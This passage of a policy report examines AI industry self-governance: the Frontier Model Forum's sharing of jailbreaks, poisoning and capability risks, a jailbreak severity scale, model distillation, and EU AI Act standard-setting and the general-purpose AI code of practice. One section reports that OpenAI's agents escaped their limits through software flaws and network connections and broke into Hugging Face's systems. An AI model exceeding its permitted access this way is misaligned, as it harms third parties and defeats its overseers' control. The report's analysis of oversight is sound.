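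The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category that covers trade associations, but unlike most of them it has a policy against lobbying. At the launch, the founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but its website no longer mentions one. Four of the six company representatives on the operating board had policy or global affairs in their job titles, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The operating board's makeup affects the Forum's priorities more than its technical exchanges, which the Forum says take place between the teams that work on safeguards.

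The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is small relative to the size of its member companies. A separate AI Safety Fund, supported by the four founders and several philanthropists, has about $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum took over management of the fund after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

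One of the fund's grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The non-profit SecureBio wrote the test, which includes original photographs and microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, so people outside the companies can also check models for this dangerous ability. It is the best-documented contribution to early detection that the Forum has helped to fund, and it came from a grant to outside researchers rather than from members sharing information with each other.

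### What the agreement covers

In 2023 the founders gave the Forum a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The members signed an information-sharing agreement about 20 months later, in March 2025. During the preceding year the Forum had worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement allows companies to share problems but does not require them to.

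The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company can share who it thinks the attackers are, how they operate, and technical traces that would help another company to recognise them.
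- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously.

Companies probably have different incentives in each category. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a member that reports one can expect useful reports in return. Attackers who try one company may also try its competitors. Dangerous capabilities are more awkward to report, because a company that describes what its unreleased model can do reveals its progress to competitors. The Forum doesn't say how many of the shared items fall into each category, so outsiders can't check whether members withhold information about capabilities.

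Only member companies may receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a pilot and limits what a recipient may do with the material to nine purposes:

1. detecting threats
2. developing models safely
3. preparing for incidents
4. evaluating models
5. improving safeguards
6. doing safety research
7. writing internal safety policies
8. monitoring for misuse or unusual behaviour
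9. finding flaws in the company's own systems

A member that receives information under the agreement could use it to generate artificial training data that closes a safety gap another member had described, but could not use a competitor's report about a new capability to build a better product. The nine permitted purposes do not include warning customers, the owners of vulnerable software, or a government. These limits apply only to recipients, so the company that found a problem can presumably still tell whoever it wants. If it tells no one outside the forum, the published rules give the other members no clear way to do so.

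The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Its public descriptions don't explain how these systems work, including whether lawyers check each item before it circulates or whether recipients learn which company it came from. Kolt and colleagues proposed removing company names to provide such protection. The limits on what companies share and how they may use it probably provide some protection, since competitors that discuss only security flaws, and only for safety purposes, have less opportunity to exchange prices or product plans.

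### What members have shared

The Forum had tried a limited exchange of information before the agreement. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum gave briefings on the main lessons and helped notify researchers at other companies. These examples are the closest the Forum's account comes to naming specific problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had already found and published these problems, so the Forum's contribution was to bring them to the attention of the right people at other companies. The Forum gives no dates and doesn't say whether any of those companies repaired a model as a result.

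Accounts of the period since the agreement are less specific. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades the large developers, concluded in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of the agreement's implementation and use "are unclear". The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that, besides the exchange of jailbreaks mentioned earlier, it had used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

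None of these documents gives the number of items members shared, when they shared them, or how long they had known about them. None includes an example of one member fixing a problem that another had discovered. Of the four questions this report considers for each case, the Forum's account answers only what kind of problem was found, and only in general terms.

NASA publishes anonymised reports from pilots, and the Forum could at least publish the number of items in each category, the usual delay before sharing, and how many led to a repair. Attackers would learn little from those figures, so the need to keep live jailbreaks secret is a weak reason to withhold them. With only six members, however, some statistics could reveal which company had a serious flaw, and a company that feared embarrassment might report less. Publishing the figures once a year, combined across all members, would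 reduce this problem.

In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale that could also help with this. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it with CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft covers jailbreaks that help a model carry out cyberattacks and scores each from zero to three on four measures. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker could do with the jailbroken model than with existing tools. Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack the jailbreak makes possible. Ease of discovery and ease of deployment measure how likely people are to find the jailbreak and use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other three can raise or lower it.

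A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic might score zero for capability gain, because criminals can already buy that service. A score of three means the jailbroken model is about as useful for attacks as one with no safeguards. A shared scale would help a company decide which of a competitor's warnings to deal with first. But capability gain is measured against the other tools attackers have, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 if those tools improve. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the scale before then. Inviting comments lets outsiders find faults in the scale, which they can't do with the private information exchange.

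The Forum has had less success in informing governments, judging by its director's testimony. In June 2026 Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the latest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In 2024 an AI agent in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, had found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google announced that its own agent had found about 20. Yet Meserole described policymakers' awareness of the trend as "relatively low".

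All of these examples were public, but few officials seem to have followed the published results closely. The Forum, which is supposed to pass information from industry to government, had not changed this after almost three years. Members also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, which may have worked better in private than Meserole's general description suggests.

### Sharing information about copied models

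Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually to get similar abilities at a much lower cost. Companies often do this with their own models. In the disputed version, adversarial distillation, a developer sends huge numbers of requests to a competitor's model, against its terms of service, and trains on the answers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, particularly by Chinese companies, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in April 2026 in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Sharing information could help because each company sees suspicious requests only on its own service, while someone trying to copy several models may use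 similar accounts and methods on all of them.

This case offers a rough test of companies' motives, because their commercial and safety interests favour the same action. One anonymous source said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, which is mainly a commercial complaint. The safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told the subcommittee that state-backed hackers could benefit from the copied abilities, and that anybody could misuse a copied model once its developer released it openly.

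The safety concern is plausible, though the evidence for it is incomplete. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its refusals to help with dangerous requests, but the three American companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. A Chinese model might be easy to misuse because its developer spent little on safeguards, and stopping distillation would not change that.

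The companies and the Forum also acted at about the same time. Google published a report on distillation on February 12, 2026, the day OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China. On February 23 Anthropic published findings that identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as offenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an issue brief on distillation under the same date. The public therefore knows the names of suspected copiers but does not know of any jailbreak that members fixed because of the agreement.

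This contrast fits the view that companies are most forthcoming when silence costs them money, but it could also have a more innocent explanation. Naming a company that copies models doesn't help anyone copy them, while describing a jailbreak can help people use it. Companies also had reason to publicise distillation, since they wanted the government to act. The private exchange on jailbreaks or biological risks could be just as active and leave no public trace.

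A warning can be useful even when the company sharing it has mixed motives. Nuclear utilities inspected each other partly to protect their own money, and their inspectors still found real hazards. But financial self-interest gives Forum members little reason to look for risks that don't cost them much, such as harm to people who are not their customers.

The companies also shared only limited information about distillation, because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. If they held back even with billions of dollars at stake, their legal worries are probably genuine. But these worries may not apply to the rest of the agreement, because discussing which customers to cut off comes closer to what antitrust law forbids than telling each other about a security flaw.

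### How the Forum's scope limits what it can find

The Forum says it keeps its scope narrow to bring together the people who can solve a problem and spare them irrelevant material. It points to other channels for general AI problems. The narrow scope is reasonable for a small body, because a company that receives hundreds of vague warnings may miss an important one.

The drawback is that members look for problems they have already defined. A new kind of fraud that spread through AI assistants might fall outside the agreement, like the unfair hiring tool mentioned earlier. Members might discuss it elsewhere, but the agreement would not prompt them to. The Forum's publications have the same emphasis. Most of its issue briefs concern biology, cybersecurity, or methods for assessing severe risks, although by 2026 it had also covered the security of AI agents and the monitoring of models' written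 reasoning.

Companies' own policies have a similar gap. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and lack a process for finding others. Forum members that rely on these frameworks therefore tend to miss the same risks, and sharing more information with each other would not correct this.

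The frameworks also contain little that would bind companies to share information. Google DeepMind's hedged promise to inform governments earned half marks. The evaluation counts transparency as part of risk governance, where the median company scored 20%. A company that combined the best governance commitments already made by any of the 12 would score 75%. The gap between the median and this combined score was wider for governance than for the other three areas assessed, so much stronger promises are evidently possible. Across all criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

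These scores involve judgement, and they measure written commitments rather than behaviour. A company could share a great deal through the Forum without promising to, or promise to share and then find reasons not to. But a government or competitor that wants to know whether it would hear about a dangerous capability has little to rely on except the written commitments.

### Legal protection and wider membership

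Companies share less when they fear the consequences, so Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. He also wanted to know when the government might have to publish information that companies had given it voluntarily. The Forum is concerned that short deadlines for mandatory reports can force companies to explain an incident before they understand it.

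Much of this is compatible with what critics want. Clearer antitrust guidance would do the public little harm if it covered only security and safety information. Rules could set a short deadline for reporting an incident to a regulator and a longer one for explaining why it happened, so that companies don't have to rush their analysis.

The harder question is what the public should get in return for legal protection. In aviation, pilots who file reports are protected from some penalties, and their reports go into a public database. Kolt and colleagues likewise proposed combining a safe harbour for developers with reports to governments and independent experts. The Forum's agreement protects exchanges between companies but does not give governments or researchers a right to see the results. Extending legal protection to the agreement in its present form would make it easier for members to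 share information, but would not give anyone else earlier warning.

The Forum plans to include more participants, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring ways to share information with governments. Its six members do not include Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral, or any Chinese company. A flaw common to many models would affect all of these companies, and their users need protection as much as anyone else's.

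However, each addition makes the exchange harder to manage. More recipients mean more chances of a leak, and giving information to foreign companies could raise export control problems, which may be one reason Meserole mentioned those laws. Chinese developers are particularly difficult to include, since members are using the Forum to defend themselves against some of them. A channel for warning Chinese developers about shared flaws would probably have to be separate from the one members use to discuss copying.

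A wider Forum would still be an industry body, and smaller companies would join on terms written by their biggest competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has raised a similar worry about safety standards. The three-year funding commitment could also be a greater burden for a small developer than for Google or Microsoft. The Forum's planned pilot would avoid some of these problems by letting companies take part in sharing without becoming full members, but it would not give them a vote on the board or on the scope of the agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, are also planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

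### The Forum and the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. There is no public record of the Forum helping to discover this. In its account of the response, OpenAI names several organisations, including the security company CrowdStrike, METR, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, but it does not name the Forum. Members may have exchanged information privately, which the agreement's confidentiality would keep hidden.

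The agreement covers both cyberattacks and model autonomy, so its scope was not the obstacle. But Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum and could not have received a warning through it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by July 24, AI industry executives were publicly demanding that OpenAI explain how the attack had happened. OpenAI replied that it would publish its findings "for everyone" after completing its review.

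A few weeks earlier, on June 3, the Forum had published a brief on securing AI agents, and Meserole summarised its advice for Congress the next day. He said that because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, developers should firmly limit the environment in which an agent runs and the tools it can use, and give it only the access it needs for its task. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had escaped through flaws in supporting software and indirect network connections, and it tightened the same kinds of limits. The Forum's members had therefore agreed on sensible precautions before the attack, but the Forum does not inspect its members, so it had no way to check whether OpenAI had taken them.

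## The European standards committee for the AI Act

In the European Union, company employees help write standards that have legal effect, unlike the guidance that the Frontier Model Forum's members write for one another. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. The companies that supply these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The Act leaves many details open. For example, it requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk that allows. The EU asked private standards organisations to fill in such details.

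### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

On May 22, 2023, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Commission did not ask a third organisation, ETSI, which sets telecoms standards. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI. The Commission issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act became law.

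CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A company, university or charity that wants to take part joins a national standards body, usually for a fee, and asks to join its delegation. Experts draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. In the full committee, national delegations take strategic decisions and vote on drafts. A "mirror committee" of interested organisations in each country decides that country's position, and the head of its delegation must follow it.

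When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote formally on the text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it. The Commission checks whether the standard satisfies the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law only after this reference is published, which is known as the presumption of conformity. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

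Companies can ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but most will probably follow it because that is easier. For most high-risk systems, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the wording of the standard largely determines how demanding the assessment is.

### Drafts from the international committee

JTC 21 often works from existing texts. ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, run their own AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritize cooperation with the global bodies as long as international standards meet European legal and market needs. They can adopt an international standard directly or change it. According to a CEN-CENELEC report of December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, across all subjects, were direct adoptions. In autumn 2024 JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben,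 published a progress chart in which more than a third of the committee's planned standards had a high or very high similarity to international ones.

A common text saves money for companies that sell in many countries. The European Commission notes in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that Europeans also took a strong part in writing some of the international standards. But companies seem to have more influence at SC 42 than at JTC 21. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, and company employees had edited six of the seven international standards with a listed editor. The consumer and union groups accredited to JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42, so they may not be able to challenge its choices until a draft reaches Europe.

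An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42's standards often contained only recommendations, because technology companies had lobbied against costly requirements. Recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 has to turn them into requirements or write its own.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and counted people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as taking part. It added a few from sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks,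 13 (9%) from civil society, and the other 29 from outside these groups.

The Commission, which has access to the register, said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the share working for companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39%, if none of the people the search missed did, to 68%, if all of them did. For a committee of 300, the range would be 26% to 78%. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the sample alone cannot prove that industry had a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants may have been, since they can win clients by advertising their committee work.

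Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. These lists are better evidence because they don't depend on who uses LinkedIn. Industry made up more than half of the French committee and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one.

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and slightly under a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American ones. These figures do not show that a few technology giants dominate, and evidence of dominance comes mainly from interviews. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, so its employees can sit in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and then realising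 that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation cannot overrule the national committee, but can influence its position while members are still discussing it.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged that "the industry still represents the majority of participants", and argued that highly technical standards need industry's knowledge. In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or industry experts may have been less likely to answer. Some of the independents could also be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with companies. Outsiders can't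 check, because the results are on an internal platform. CEN and CENELEC contributed a statement to the Commission's reply about their confidentiality rules and their efforts to inform the public, but it doesn't cover who the members work for.

### Why consumer groups and unions take part less

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to representation in standard-setting. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ECOS represents the environment, and Small Business Standards represents small companies. All four receive EU funding and can join the discussions, but none can vote. Even if their experts persuade a working group, the national delegations can reject the result.

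Taking part also takes money and time. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission says that EU funding mostly offsets the groups' costs, but that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills still hinder them. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described attending the meetings and combining everyone's feedback as a full-time job. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for 20 years.

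Even so, these groups have more influence in JTC 21 than one would expect from their numbers. ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards leads the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, although it speaks for businesses rather than for the people their systems affect. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and helps to produce a public newsletter, but the committee's confidentiality rules apply to the newsletter too. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

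Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, argue that standards organisations should not handle the most contested subjects. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take over where suppliers' interests directly conflict with those of the people affected, or where protecting those people is politically controversial. After an open public process, it would issue common specifications, which are rules the AI Act already allows it to write.

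Yeung and Shaw's case is strongest on fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can measure and people rarely dispute. Deciding how much bias to allow in a hiring system means weighing applicants' rights against employers' costs, and engineers have no special authority to do that. Sorting subjects into the two tracks would be harder, because a standard on risk management involves both engineering and rights. Yeung and Shaw accept that the criteria need more work. Companies could lobby the Commission instead, though the public could hold it to account more easily. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

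### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On July 16, 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 2025/1974/MIK on September 26 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Commission had said it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. In her opening letter (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), Anjinho wrote that she found this difficult to reconcile with recent rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court had required the Commission to monitor such work in detail, and in 2024 it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

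In its reply of February 12, 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final drafts, but it resisted most of the demands for openness. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. It also argued that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

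Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI suppliers and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason to let suppliers take part, but a poor reason to keep experts' affiliations secret, since publishing them would not exclude anyone.

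Anjinho was dissatisfied with the level of transparency. On April 30, 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for talks before June 16 on whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards organisations more open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on November 27. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her requests.

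### What the committee brought to light

The clearest fault found was in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage their AI. American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it for the Act's quality management requirement, according to the expert who worked on both committees. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The standard also covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

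The same expert said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it as a basis for law. The Commission's research centre had warned in 2023 that international work did not fully match the Act, and by January 2025 the Commission had said publicly that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever did not fit. The resulting European standard received its reference in the Official Journal in October 2026, so replacing the text took much longer than recognising the mismatch.

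Companies don't get credit for this discovery in any of these accounts, though they might deserve some. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what in a meeting unless the official minutes record it or the person agrees. A company expert could therefore have spotted the problem first without the public knowing.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts that JTC 21 was preparing for the Act and found other faults. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. JTC 21's experts learned from the review what the Commission expected of them. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission described the faults only in these general terms and did not say which drafts had them.

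Several Commission officials also attend JTC 21 meetings as observers, without voting or drafting. The Commission says this helps it catch problems early that would stop a standard from getting its reference. It used to rely on outside consultants to assess standards, and such problems often emerged only when a standard was finished. Participation plausibly revealed faults sooner here, but the participant is the regulator rather than a company, and the evidence is the regulator's own account.

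JTC 21 also has to decide what counts as passing a test. The Commission's checklist requires reproducible tests, and its summary of the 2025 review does not list missing test methods among the main faults. But a reproducible test is of limited use without agreement on an acceptable result. For example, a test could measure how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified men and women. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap to allow. Standards organisations tend to avoid that decision by prescribing steps instead of results, which Hallensleben said makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every step for finding and reducing bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

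All of these faults were in rules. The public accounts of JTC 21's work don't mention the committee finding a dangerous flaw in a particular AI system, and it would have little chance to find one because it does not test products.

### The delays and the 2026 postponement

JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. A European standard takes about six years on average, and JTC 21 had little more than two years from the Commission's first request. It also had to turn rights into technical requirements, which no committee writing harmonised standards had done before.

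The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to write standards at the global level. The companies may have had that motive, but the interviewees offered no direct evidence of a plan, and the disagreement over the text is enough to explain the delay. Adopting the international standard unchanged would have been quicker but would have given legal backing to the wrong definition of risk.

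The EU then postponed the duties themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, gives two reasons in its preamble, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The new ones are:

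- December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards appear. If a standard is still missing in December 2027, companies will have to show that they comply without it, and small companies will probably find that hardest.

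The postponement also benefits companies, whether or not any of them caused it, by reducing the number of systems that the Act will cover. In general, a high-risk system that goes on sale before the relevant date falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have been subject to them under the original timetable, but may now avoid them as long as its design stays much the same.

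The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, notes that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management. A company must still show separately that its data, accuracy and human oversight meet the Act's other requirements.

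On October 6, 2026, the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that it would also set clearer deadlines, make the process more transparent and allow greater use of alternative technical specifications. The last change would give the EU more ways to act when a committee is late, but Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to take over contested subjects from the start. The Commission also wants to involve more researchers, civil society groups and public authorities, and to make about 3,650 harmonised standards free to access, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* in the Romanian newspaper Gândul. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to consider the proposal.

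## The drafting of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU asked independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Gemini, rather than wait for JTC 21 to write a standard. The experts published three drafts before the final text, the third with notes on the changes since the second. JTC 21's drafts are confidential, so the code's public drafts offer a rare chance to compare successive versions of an AI rule with what companies and their critics wanted.

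Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models in the middle of negotiating the AI Act, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead of strict binding rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical account of technology lobbying published by the Dutch research group SOMO. The result was legal duties in the Act and a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. A company that does not sign the code must prove compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it gives companies less legal protection than following a harmonised standard.

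### Who wrote it and who could comment

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, choosing them for their expertise and their lack of financial interests in the outcome. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most capable models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance, and one of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the proposal by Kolt and colleagues for reporting incidents to governments. Companies could comment on the text but did not write it, whereas in JTC 21 their employees often do the drafting.

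More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first draft came out on November 14, 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second came out on December 19, and they had just under four weeks, over Christmas and New Year. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text on July 10, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

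According to IRIS Merlin (2025), a European legal newsletter, the chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, the Act's term for the companies that develop these models. The first was on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared.

### The investigation into privileged access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that these workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage. It draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of organisations invited to the workshops. The other 350 or so participants in the process could not attend, and sources said the organisers never sent these participants the minutes, despite a commitment to do so.

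Civil society groups took part in working group meetings and large plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an app, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

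Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the number of organisations, but a small workshop with the people writing the text is more useful than a place in a plenary of several hundred. Developers know how they test their models and which duties they could carry out, which is a good reason to hold such workshops but does not explain why the other participants never saw the minutes.

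The investigators also questioned the role of three contractors, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, which helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the contractors summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of the Centre. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not illegal or automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. Nobody has identified a comment that the contractors distorted or left out.

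The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators' questions by publication. Wavestone cited its clients' privacy, and the other two contractors did not respond. The chairs had openly listed the provider workshops in the third draft as one feature of the process, but what companies said there was secret.

### The list of risks

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft listed six of these risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated the risks that providers had to assess from "additional risks for consideration", which they could choose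 to assess. Van der Geest said the optional risks included those to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional group, in papers they sent to EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. The companies could also have taken the wording from a trade association, but in either case officials were not hearing two independent opinions.

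In an open letter, civil society groups argued that protections against rights violations, privacy breaches and child sexual abuse material should not be voluntary. Reporters Without Borders wanted the code to address deepfakes and propaganda, and eventually left the process.

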